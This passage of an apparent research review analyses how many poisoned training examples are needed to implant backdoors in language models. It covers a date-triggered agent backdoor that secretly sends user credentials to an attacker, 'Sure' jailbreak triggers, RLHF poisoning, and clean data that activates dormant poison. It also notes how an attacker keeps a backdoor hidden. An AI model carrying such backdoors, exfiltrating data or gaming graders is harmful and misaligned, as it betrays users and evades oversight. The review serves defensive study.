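In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a more elaborate behavior in an AI agent, a model that acts by sending commands, known as tool calls, to other software. When the date in the agent's instructions falls in a year chosen by the attacker, the agent carries out the user's request and adds a second call that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. Its reply mentions only the work the user asked for.

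The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, in 161 runs. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181, with four seeds per combination near the threshold. They counted the backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%.

Training runs commonly installed the backdoor once the dataset had about 1,000 poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 installed it, even when poisoned examples made up almost half of the dataset, which is strong evidence against using the poison rate as a measure of dose.

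Pallakonda and colleagues also group the runs by poison rate and find no steady trend. The backdoor installed in 22 of 48 runs with a rate between 25% and 35%, but in only 6 of 17 between 35% and 45%. That dip could easily be chance, and the success rate rises overall, from 0 of 18 runs in the lowest group to all 4 in the highest. It should rise somewhat even if only the count matters, because adding poisoned examples raises both the count and the rate.

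They conclude that the count decides whether the backdoor installs but not how strong it is afterward. Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples ended with ASRs of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning. The spread in ASRs also suggests that 750 examples are necessary but not sufficient.

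The conclusion about strength follows partly from the definition of installation. A backdoor counts as installed only if its ASR is at least 90%, so the strength of installed backdoors can vary by at most 10 percentage points. The run in which the agent leaked credentials in 88.6% of triggered conversations counts as a failure.

In a simpler task, the number of poisoned examples clearly affected how often the backdoor worked, at least within a narrow range. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights to label prompts as malicious or benign, and added a backdoor that makes it label malicious prompts as benign. The mean ASR over three seeds rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. At 15 examples the standard deviation was only 9 percentage points, so the 31% mean was not an average of seeds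 where the backdoor always worked and seeds where it never did.

In SilentCall, the ratio of poisoned to benign data affected whether an installed backdoor stayed tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors went off on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. With 795 benign examples, the median backdoored model sent the malicious call on 94% of ordinary requests. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and at least as many benign ones.

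The same runs also limit the gradient-step hypothesis. Training lasted two epochs in batches of 32, so a run with 3,181 benign examples and just under 750 poisoned ones would take about 245 steps, nearly all of them with some poison. Such a run falls below the threshold for installation. Yet 11 runs with 795 benign examples installed the backdoor, even though the largest possible run at that level would take only 248 steps. The number of steps with at least one poisoned example therefore can't be the whole explanation. The amount of poison in each step must matter too, even if it has diminishing returns.

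### Why the threshold differs between behaviors

Some behaviors, at the other extreme, take only a few dozen examples to learn. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, trained models to answer "Sure" to harmful requests that contain a trigger word. Each poisoned response was only that word, so the training responses contained no harmful text. In Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, the share of triggered responses that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. The threshold was about the same in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

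Tan and colleagues separately measured how often the model went on to give a harmful answer. In the smaller Llama model, this rate leveled off at around 80%, also from about 50 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to say "Sure" at a similar dose, but then ended its response, so its rate of harmful answers was close to zero. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3.5-turbo's stronger safety training. Another possibility is that OpenAI's service included the end-of-response token in the loss and the Llama setup did not. In either case, the same poisoned examples can appear highly effective or harmless depending on whether researchers count "Sure" replies or harmful answers.

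In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 7 billion weights to reason for longer the more times a trigger is repeated in the prompt. They used 100 clean examples and two equal-sized groups of poisoned examples, one with a single trigger and one with the trigger repeated twice. Twenty examples in each poisoned group were enough to make two triggers produce longer reasoning than one, and the gap tended to widen as the groups grew.

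The table compares the approximate thresholds, both in examples and in exposures.

| Behavior | Study | Poisoned examples needed | Exposures | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong one-word label, 1.5-billion-weight model | Lelle | 15 to 25 | about 85 to 140 | ASR rises from 31% to 100% |
| "Sure" in reply to harmful requests | Tan and colleagues | 20 to 50 | 20 to 50 | nearly 100% of replies begin with "Sure" |
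| Longer reasoning | Yi and colleagues | 40 (20 per trigger strength) | 200 | two triggers give longer output than one |
| Switch to German, GPT-3.5-turbo | Souly and colleagues | 50 to 90 | 50 to 90 | ASR above 80% |
| Gibberish, learned in pretraining | Souly and colleagues | more than 100, at most 250 | same | perplexity rises by more than 50 |
| Hidden tool call | Pallakonda and colleagues | at least 750 | at least 1,500 | ASR of at least 90% |

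Part of the variation comes from training. Lelle trained for a fixed 200 steps, which is more than five passes through a dataset of about 570 examples. The one-word label looks easier to implant than "Sure" if we count poisoned examples, but harder if we count how often the model saw them. Lelle also found that five poisoned examples gave a model with 7 billion weights an ASR of 58% but showed no effect on the smaller model. Reducing the LoRA rank from 16 to 8, which halves the number of trained weights, cut the smaller model's ASR at 25 examples from 100% to 53%. A different trigger phrase reduced it to 79%.

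The behavior being taught probably matters too. A model that classifies prompts already uses both labels, and "Sure" is a common way to begin a reply, so in these cases the model only needs to learn when to produce a word. A reasoning model can already think at length, so Yi and colleagues' examples mainly have to teach it to do so when it sees the trigger. That may be why a few dozen examples are enough even though the responses are long.

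The hidden tool call is a long, specific command that the model would be very unlikely to produce otherwise, and a mistake anywhere in it could make it useless. The trigger is also subtle, because the benign examples include the same kinds of conversation with a date from another year. The model has to produce the extra call in one case and omit it in a nearly identical one. Other agent attacks do not provide a comparable count. For example, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets the amount of poison as a share of pretraining tokens.

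These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how much each factor contributes. A comparison within one study is more informative. When Tan and colleagues replaced the harmful requests in the training data with harmless ones but still tested the models on harmful requests, the "Sure" backdoor needed about 150 poisoned examples instead of 50, even though the response was the same single word. The threshold therefore depends on both the behavior and how closely the poisoned prompts resemble those on which the backdoor is meant to work.

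### Documents or tokens?

Souly and colleagues' results are strong evidence against measuring dose as a percentage, but they do not establish that documents are the right unit. Suppose a corpus of T tokens contains k poisoned documents with an average length of ℓ tokens. It then has kℓ poisoned tokens, and its token poison rate is kℓ/T. The pretraining experiments varied k and T but kept ℓ the same. They show that success depends on k rather than on k/T. Because ℓ was constant, it is equally true that success depends on kℓ rather than on kℓ/T.

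The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The results therefore support the claim that poisoning takes a fixed number of tokens just as well as the claim that it takes a fixed number of documents. Documents varied in length because the amount of gibberish was random, but the total over 250 documents varies by only a percent or two, which could not have produced a noticeable difference between runs.

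The experiments in the appendices vary the density and spacing of the poison, the checkpoint, the learning rate, the order of the data and the amount of later clean training, but not the length of the poisoned documents. In the Pythia experiments, every poisoned sequence had 300 tokens of German. The fine-tuning studies have the same limitation. Tan and colleagues always used a one-word response, and Pallakonda and colleagues added the same command to every poisoned conversation. Within each study, more poisoned examples meant proportionally more poisoned text, more target tokens and more appearances of the trigger.

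Two further pretraining runs would begin to separate these measures. In the original experiment, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each worked, but 100 did not. The first new run would use 100 documents of 4,200 tokens each, for the same 420,000 tokens as the 250 that worked. The second would use 250 documents of 672 tokens each, for the same amount of text as the 100 that failed. If success depends on the number of tokens, the first run should succeed and the second should fail. If it depends on the number of documents, the results should be reversed.

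The number of documents can be expected to matter more for these backdoors because the trigger appears once in each document and is most informative about the first few target tokens. After a dozen words of gibberish or German, the preceding text already suggests that more will follow, so the model learns less about the trigger from later tokens. A longer document also adds its extra tokens to the same gradient step, and in the Pythia experiments, adding more poison to a step had diminishing returns. But those experiments added separate sequences, each with its own trigger, so they are only indirect evidence about length.

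However, a longer document has more weight under token-mean loss, and each additional target token trains the model further to produce the behavior. That could matter more for a behavior like the hidden tool call, where the model has to learn unfamiliar content as well as a trigger.

Anthropic plays down the finding's value to attackers, partly by arguing that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page "could always simply make the webpage bigger". That would work if the effect depends on the amount of text, but if it depends on the number of documents, a bigger page would help only if it repeated the trigger many times or the training software split it into many separate sequences.

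## Can clean data weaken or strengthen the same poison?

In the dilution experiments, adding unrelated clean data made little difference to a backdoor. Other researchers have found that clean data weakens poison, and in some cases activates poison that has almost no effect by itself. The outcome depends largely on whether the clean examples contain the trigger and how closely they resemble the poisoned ones.

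### When clean data weakens the poison

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. They poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of about 42,500 comparisons.

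The reward model was easy to corrupt. On prompts containing the trigger, an unpoisoned reward model scored the safer response higher in 73% of pairs, and poisoning 212 comparisons (0.5%) cut this to 43%. The language model was much harder to corrupt, and at both 7 billion and 13 billion weights the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned.

This floor applies to a backdoor that works on any harmful request. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only prompts about one topic, 3% was enough for a backdoor on that topic. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes an even narrower attack on RLHF that makes a model mention a chosen entity with a chosen sentiment. In many of its experiments, a few poisoned samples gave success rates above 95%.

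It is also unclear whether the floor is a percentage or a count, because the dataset had a fixed size. Rando and Tramèr argue that the rate matters more. Two epochs of reinforcement learning at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one epoch at 5%, although the language model was trained on more poisoned prompts in total (about 2,550 against 2,130). But the reward model was also less corrupted at 3%. It scored the safer response higher in 38% of triggered pairs, compared with 28% at 5%, so each poisoned prompt probably had less effect.

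Clean data also weakens subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of the teacher model that wrote its training data, even though the data shows no sign of the trait. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schrodi and colleagues in which the trait almost stopped transferring when an unbiased teacher wrote a quarter of the data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), teachers with a favorite animal wrote 10,000 lists of numbers, and the student's preference for that animal weakened as the researchers replaced more of the lists with random numbers or with lists from an unbiased teacher.

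Replacing poison with clean data changes the amount of both. Clarke and colleagues instead kept the poison fixed at 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. After training on these alone, the open 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B gave harmful or malicious answers to 19% to 25% of unrelated questions. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions and answers reduced this to 3% to 6%, about the same as before this training.

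The result was very different when the poisoned examples had a distinctive system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that the clean examples lacked. The share of harmful answers was 49% to 54% with that prompt and 3% to 5% without it. The prompt's explicit request for malice may explain part of the high rate, but the rate was still 39% to 44% with a meaningless tag instead and 6,000 poisoned examples. Clean data therefore suppressed the behavior on ordinary prompts in both cases, but not on prompts that contained the trigger.

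### When clean data activates the poison

In that experiment, the poison also worked without clean data. Clarke and colleagues mainly study poison that works only when diluted with clean data, which they call "homeopathic learning". In their main experiment, the German-speaking teacher described earlier writes its number lists for users with one particular first name, which is the trigger. The original model writes the clean lists for users who have a different name or give no name.

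Qwen3-8B never responded in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it responded in German to 72% of chat prompts that contained the trigger name and to none that contained another name.

Adding clean data also adds training steps, so the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. The rate stayed at zero. With 100,000 different poisoned lists and no clean ones, it never exceeded 4%. They did not repeat the control for the smaller mixtures, but a second design avoids the problem by keeping the total at 30,000 lists. There, the rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. In a repeat of the experiment, the peak was lower and came when 35% of the lists were poisoned, so its exact position is uncertain.

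In another experiment, which involves no teacher, the poisoned examples ask for a bird species and answer with a name that was used in the 1830s but has since disappeared. The clean examples answer with names that have survived. Both sets of names come from the same 1830s-era book. Trained on 600 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B rarely adopted a 19th-century persona when answering general questions. When 20,000 clean examples were added, it did so in 72% of its answers to prompts with the trigger name.

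When the total was fixed at 5,000 bird names, 100 poisoned examples gave a mean rate of at least 39%, while 3,000 gave less than 5%. The rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. A human rater checked 220 answers that the judge had marked as 19th-century, all from a second model, and found a coherent persona in only 56%. The judge's leniency would not explain why the rate rises and then falls.

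The reward-hacking experiment tests a safety method called inoculation prompting. Developers who have to train on examples of bad behavior add a system prompt requesting that behavior, so that the model associates it with the request and behaves well otherwise. Here the bad behavior was gaming the criterion used to grade a task. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 4.3% before this training and 6.7% after training on 970 poisoned examples, but 15.7% after training on 194 poisoned and 776 clean ones. Every run took the same number of steps. The rates come from each run's best epoch, which inflates them slightly.

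Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7, then tested whether the patch would make it misread other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this error rate sixfold, even though the classifier saw each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38.

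| Behavior | Poison alone | With clean data | With clean data, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Misreading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

### Which clean data works, and how much poison it needs

To strengthen the poison, the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German backdoor disappeared. The 19th-century persona did not appear with general instructions either. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instructions raised the misalignment rate slightly, to 9.7%, while math problems left it at 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone.

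Unrelated data doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of related data. Replacing half of the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers from 34% to 28% or 10%, depending on who wrote the answers to those instructions.

Poison also has no effect below a minimum amount. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists. The rate of German answers at the end of training was 18% with 500 poisoned lists, 33% with 650 and 70% with 1,500. Increasing the number to 5,000 made little difference, with a rate of 72%.

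With only 500 poisoned lists, adding enough clean data weakened the backdoor. The best rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. Batch size also mattered. With 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor never appeared with batches of 64 or fewer, but it appeared in one of three runs with batches of 128 and in all three with batches of 256. One of the runs with batches of 256 reached only 2%.

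Clarke and colleagues note that the backdoor starts to appear at about one poisoned example per batch. This can't be a strict requirement, because 1,500 poisoned lists still worked at one list per two batches. In the Pythia experiments, concentrating the poison made it less efficient, but those batches were far more heavily poisoned.

These experiments also give mixed evidence on whether repeating examples works as well as adding new ones. Qwen3-8B reached a rate of 84% after seeing 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists once, compared with 72% and 77% in two sets of runs that saw a tenth as many lists ten times each. But repetition did not make up for having fewer examples when Gemma-3-4b-it, an open Google model with 4 billion weights, was trained on poison alone. Ten passes through 50,000 poisoned lists produced some German, with an average best rate of 26%, while fifty passes through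 15,000 produced none, despite 50% more exposures.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues propose that the model associates the trait with the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, instead of the trigger. The two always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model could learn either association. The task is much more prominent than a name, so associating the trait with it takes a smaller change to the model. The trait then doesn't appear in tests because ordinary chat prompts don't contain the task. In their explanation, clean examples show the task without the trait, which makes the trigger a better predictor of the trait.

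They formalize this as a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Let θ be the amount of the trait in each poisoned response, and let b_task and b_trig be the amounts that the fitted model attributes to the task and the trigger. Leaving out random noise, the model minimizes

n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + (a + q·n_c)·b_task² + c·b_trig².

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c, measured in examples, are penalties that keep the model close to its original state. Together they have the same effect as adding clean examples, a of them with only the task and c with only the trigger. Because the task is the more prominent feature, a is much smaller than c.

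Let r be the part of θ that remains unexplained. At the minimum, the pull of the poisoned data on each coefficient, n_p·r, equals the pull of its penalty. This gives b_trig = n_p·r/c and b_task = n_p·r/(a + q·n_c). The two amounts and r add up to θ, so the fraction of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger, L = b_trig/θ, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The term c/n_p is large when there is too little poison, and the last term is large when there is too little contrast. The researchers chose the constants a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03. L is not an ASR, and the closeness of 0.76 to the observed 72% has no significance because the constants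 are illustrative.

The formula may also explain why clean data often makes no difference. Once there is plenty of contrast, L depends almost entirely on n_p. In the example above, unlimited clean data would raise L only from 0.76 to 0.77. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, nearly the whole corpus was ordinary text without the trigger, so even the smallest corpus may have provided enough contrast. In their fine-tuning experiments on harmful requests, the contrast came from the refusals that accompanied the poisoned examples. This is only a possible explanation, since Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

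Measurements inside the network support the idea that the model first associates the trait with the task. Clarke and colleagues compared the internal states of two trained students with those of the original model. The student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved slightly toward the state that an instruction to speak German produces, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger name. The student trained on the mixture moved about six times as far toward that state on prompts with the name, and hardly at all toward it on others. Poison can therefore change the model without visibly affecting its answers.

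But several results don't fit the formula:

- With poison alone, L can never exceed a/(a + c), about 0.03 here. Gemma-3-4b-it nevertheless learned the German backdoor from poison alone, and two runs with 200,000 poisoned lists both reached 100%.
- The formula has no batches, so it can't explain why too much clean data weakens a small amount of poison.
- More examples of both kinds should always increase L. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave a misalignment rate of 70%, but 150,000 of each gave only 26%. With the same constants and q = 1, L would rise from 0.75 to 0.98.
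- It leaves out the optimizer. Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor with AdamW but never with plain gradient descent.

The position of the peak is also hard to explain. For a dataset of fixed size, the formula puts the best poisoned fraction at √q/(1 + √q), which is one half when the tasks match exactly. A peak at 30% implies that q is only about 0.18, which is surprisingly low for number lists written in response to nearly identical prompts.

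### Clean responses with the trigger and without it

None of the clean examples in the homeopathic experiments contain the trigger. Clean responses to prompts that do contain it weaken the poison instead, because they contradict the association the model learns from the poison.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this with six unwanted behaviors, including flattery, writing in capital letters and dangerous medical advice. In about three-quarters of their 5,000 training examples, a system prompt asked for the behavior and the response showed it. That system prompt served as the trigger. The rest were clean responses under various other prompts. The researchers then replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of the responses under the trigger with clean responses to the same requests.

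The behavior weakened roughly in proportion to the share of these responses replaced, so replacing half cut its strength under the trigger by about half. On other prompts, its average score changed little, from 22.9 to 20.2 out of 100. The replacement also reduced the number of poisoned examples from 3,750 to 1,875. That reduction alone probably wouldn't halve the effect, because extra poison usually matters little above the threshold, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing poisoned examples from the effect of adding the replacements.

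Another comparison in the same study keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a password to the system prompt of every poisoned example. About 375 clean responses had the same system prompt with the wrong password or none, so they lacked the full trigger. For a control model, the researchers used the same responses but removed all the passwords, so the clean and poisoned examples had identical system prompts. With the full trigger, flattery scored 75 in the password model and 66 in the control, capital letters 87 and 78, and poetic style 70 and 58. The difference for capital letters could be due to chance. In general, though, the clean responses weakened the behavior more when their system prompt was identical to the poisoned one.

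Next-token training could produce this pattern. If a model can't use the prompt to distinguish two kinds of example, its loss is lowest when it gives each kind of response as often as it appears in the training data. In the control, 9% of the responses under the trigger prompt were clean, so the behavior should appear somewhat less often. The poison rate among examples with the trigger may therefore predict a backdoor's strength much better than the rate over the whole dataset. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the rate among examples with the trigger was 100% however much clean text they added.

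The contrasting examples without the trigger also have to be free of the behavior. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced 5% of the distinct clean responses under other prompts with responses that showed the behavior, the behavior's average score on prompts that did not ask for it rose from 22 to 30.

A dose measured on the poisoned examples alone therefore can't predict their effect. Adding 100,000 clean number lists raised ASR from 0% to 72%, even though the poison count stayed the same and the example poison rate fell below 5%. A useful measure would also have to include the number of clean examples that have the poison's task but not its trigger, and the fraction of triggered examples that are clean. Without these figures, someone testing the poisoned file by itself could conclude that it is harmless, even though it would create a backdoor when added to another company's training set.

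## Does the target's share of the loss set the strength?

Testing whether the amount of target text matters requires keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the share of the loss that falls on the target tokens. Sun and colleagues did this in *PoisonForge*, the benchmark that supplied the 1,010-example dataset in the first section. A larger share usually made the attack stronger, but ASR also varied widely between settings with the same share.

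### How PoisonForge works

The attacker wants the model to mention a chosen entity, without a trigger phrase, whenever it does one kind of writing, such as composing a poem from a title. The entity is a year, a bird, a Central American country or a male pop singer. In the fixed version, only one particular entity counts, while in the category version any member of a list does.

Sun and colleagues added the 10 poisoned examples to 50 clean ones from each of 20 ordinary tasks. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion weights, for six epochs. Unless stated otherwise, they used LoRA and completion-only loss. They gave each model 500 new prompts for the poisoned task and counted an output as a success if it contained the entity.

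When the poisoned responses were nominally 500 words long, the mean attack success rate was 38.8% across all 12 models and 16 versions of the attack. Eleven of the models exceeded 70% on the version that worked best against them. On other tasks, the entity appeared in about 0.5% of outputs.

### Five mentions instead of one

Putting five mentions of a fixed entity in each poisoned response, instead of one, raised the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 26.0% to 57.7%. For a category, the rate rose from 21.1% to 50.4%. The number of poisoned examples and their nominal length stayed the same, so the target's share of the loss grew about fivefold. On the poem task, the gain appeared in every model and for every type of entity.

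Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to stronger supervision from the additional target tokens. However, a model that has learned to repeat the entity also has more chances to succeed, since one appearance is enough. Five independent attempts, each with a 26% chance of success, would produce at least one success in 78% of outputs. The observed rate was lower, at 57.7%, so the model could have reached it without learning any individual mention better.

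Adding mentions also moves the first one earlier. If mentions are placed at random, a single mention falls halfway through the response on average, while the first of five falls a sixth of the way through. Early placement raises ASR by itself, as the next section shows.

The extra mentions also probably add less than five times the training. Once the entity has appeared in a response, the model can copy it from the earlier text, so later mentions are easier to predict and change the model's weights less.

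A smaller experiment varied both the number of examples and the number of mentions. It used only Qwen-2-7B, on the harder task of writing a story around given facts. The table shows the mean ASR over four versions of the attack, with a country or a singer as the entity.

| Poisoned examples | One mention each | Five mentions each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 23.6% |

Neither change did much alone, but together they roughly quadrupled ASR. The dose may be the total number of mentions, with little effect up to 50 and a clear one at 100. Or there may be a minimum number of examples below which extra mentions have no effect. The data can't distinguish the two, particularly because the ASR of one version of the attack fell from 19.6% to 9.0% when the number of examples doubled, a drop Sun and colleagues suspect was chance.

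### Longer responses

When each response mentioned a fixed entity once, the mean ASR was 33.7% for responses of nominally 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words. Ten responses of 100 words make up about 0.8% of the dataset's tokens, and ten of 1,000 words make up about 7%. The token poison rate therefore rose roughly ninefold while the mean ASR fell by two-thirds, which makes the token poison rate a misleading measure of dose for this kind of attack.

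Sun and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to dilution, since the entity makes up a smaller fraction of a longer response. How much the entity's share of the loss falls depends on how the loss is averaged. They used Hugging Face's fine-tuning trainer, whose current version applies token-mean loss.

*PoisonForge* does not give the software version, and older versions had the gradient-accumulation error. But two of the models are from the Qwen-3 family, released in 2025, after the error was fixed. Software recent enough to load them would normally include the fix, so token-mean loss is the most likely rule.

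Under token-mean loss, the dilution could be small. In the earlier batch of 32 sequences, making the poisoned response ten times longer lowered the target's weight by only 12.5%. If the clean responses in that batch had 20 tokens each instead of 200, the weight would fall by 56%. Sun and colleagues report neither the batch size nor the average length of the clean responses, so the actual reduction is unknown.

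Dilution also can't explain a decline in a model that has fully learned the pattern. Suppose the entity appears once, at a random place, in a response of n tokens. A model that matched this frequency but ignored what it had already written would start the entity with probability 1/n at each token. The chance of at least one appearance would be about 63%, whether n was 133 or 1,333. Dilution could still slow learning, and six epochs with ten examples may well be too few for the model to fully learn the pattern.

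Response length affects more than the target's share of the loss. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it could be harder for a model to fit the entity into a long text while keeping the text coherent, though a longer text also offers more places to mention it. To test the role of difficulty, they moved the entity within responses of the same length. The attack success rate changed substantially, so difficulty can't be the only cause.

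The stated lengths are also unreliable. The ten "500-word" examples average about 225 words (300 tokens), including the prompt, because the model that wrote the poisoned responses was told to use "at most 500 words". It was given a similar cap for the short responses and a target of around 1,000 words for the long ones.

This changes the shape of the decline. If the nominal lengths are right, ASR falls by about 3 percentage points per doubling from short to medium responses, then by about 15 points in the single doubling from medium to long. If the medium responses instead had 225 words and the others were close to their stated lengths, ASR falls by about 7 points per doubling throughout. The apparent collapse beyond 500 words could therefore be an effect of mislabeled lengths.

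Not every individual series declines steadily, although Sun and colleagues describe the drop as monotonic across all models and entity types. For Qwen-2-7B and a fixed year, ASR was 35.1% with short responses, 4.4% with medium ones and 13.2% with long ones. Results for individual settings can be noisy. When the researchers repeated some experiments with different samples of training data, the standard deviation was below 7 points for averages over entity types but reached 16 points for some single entities.

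### Longer targets

While *PoisonForge* lengthens the ordinary text around the target, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) lengthened the target itself in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They trained a diffusion language model with 139 million weights from scratch and poisoned 1% of its examples by adding a trigger to the text and a fixed target string before the output. The targets were 1, 5, 26 or 36 tokens long.

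The ASR was only 1.56% for the one-token target and about 53% for the 36-token target. Cao and colleagues identify both extremes as weak points of ordinary poisoning, so the best length appears to lie between them. A longer target makes up a larger share of the loss, but the model also has more tokens to get right.

These four targets were different strings, and some may have been easier to learn for reasons other than length. The training method could also put very short targets at a disadvantage. A diffusion model's loss counts only hidden tokens, so when a target is a single token, it is sometimes left unhidden and the model learns nothing from it in that example. The experiment still gives reason not to assume that short targets are easy to learn.

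### Changing the weights instead of the text

Changing the loss function avoids these problems because the text stays the same. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a loss that reinforces the target content in poisoned responses and penalizes it in clean ones. They report that this raised the attack success rate by around 30% on average.

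Sun and colleagues lowered the target's share of the loss by including the prompts in the loss. The mean attack success rate across three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%.

| Model | Completion-only loss | Full-token loss | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% | −21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% | −50% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% | −88% |

All three models trained on the same kinds of examples, so the target's share should have fallen by about the same factor in each, apart from small differences in tokenization. But the relative drop in ASR was four times as large in Qwen-2-7B as in Gemma-2-9B. The share helps predict the direction of the change but is of little use for predicting its size.

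Full-token loss lowers the weight of the clean responses as well as the target, so the target loses weight relative to the prompts but not to the clean responses. Since an adaptive optimizer keeps its overall step size roughly constant, the change may act like a lower learning rate for all the responses, and the model would then learn the clean tasks more slowly too. Sun and colleagues give benchmark scores for LoRA and full fine-tuning but not for full-token loss, so it is unclear how much ordinary learning was lost along with the attack.

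The number of prompt tokens is also a poor guide to their influence. Examples of the same task share much of their instruction text, which the model is trained on repeatedly over six epochs. Once the model predicts that text well, it contributes little to the gradient.

In other training data, too, some tokens can contribute far more than others. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured the loss of each token in long reasoning texts used to fine-tune Qwen3-8B. About 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training, and about 75% did afterward. A loss of 0.1 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 0.9, so for most tokens the gradient on the correct token's score was less than a tenth of its maximum size. A small set of poorly predicted tokens supplied most of the training signal, and an attacker's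 unexpected word could easily be one of these in a poisoned example.

### Prompt weights in ordinary fine-tuning

Developers can count prompts partially by multiplying the loss on prompt tokens by a number between zero and one, called the prompt loss weight. OpenAI's fine-tuning service once offered this setting, with a default of 0.01, but removed it in early 2024.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten prompt weights on two 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets, for a total of 60 training runs. The datasets differed mainly in the ratio of response length to prompt length. If that ratio is R, each prompt token has a weight of w, and each response token has a weight of one, then the prompts receive w/(w + R) of the total loss weight. The table shows this share.

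| Response length divided by prompt length | w = 0.01 | w = 0.24 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 11% | 75% | 92% |
| 3.27 | 0.3% | 7% | 23% |
| 7.83 | 0.1% | 3% | 11% |

The prompt weight had a statistically significant effect on performance only in the dataset with short responses, probably because prompts never account for more than a quarter of the loss in the other two. The best weight for that dataset, estimated from a fitted curve, was about 0.24. But the best weight depended on the test. Small weights worked best on multiple-choice questions and some short answers, while weights near one worked best for long answers.

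In poisoned data too, moving from completion-only to full-token loss multiplies the target's share by R/(1 + R). The share would fall by 92% in a dataset with R = 0.08, but by only 11% with R = 7.83. If dilution explains the *PoisonForge* result, full-token loss should offer little protection when responses are much longer than prompts. Sun and colleagues did not vary this ratio, so their average reduction of about half may not hold for other datasets.

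Huerta-Enochian and Ko also found that prompt weights help by regularizing the model. They rejected the usual explanation, that the weights make training more stable, because the loss fluctuated more at small nonzero weights than with the prompts masked. With short responses, small prompt weights kept the trained model closer to the original, but weights above 0.1 moved it much farther away. Full-token loss, which is a prompt weight of 1, therefore does not necessarily weaken an attack by holding the model near its starting point.

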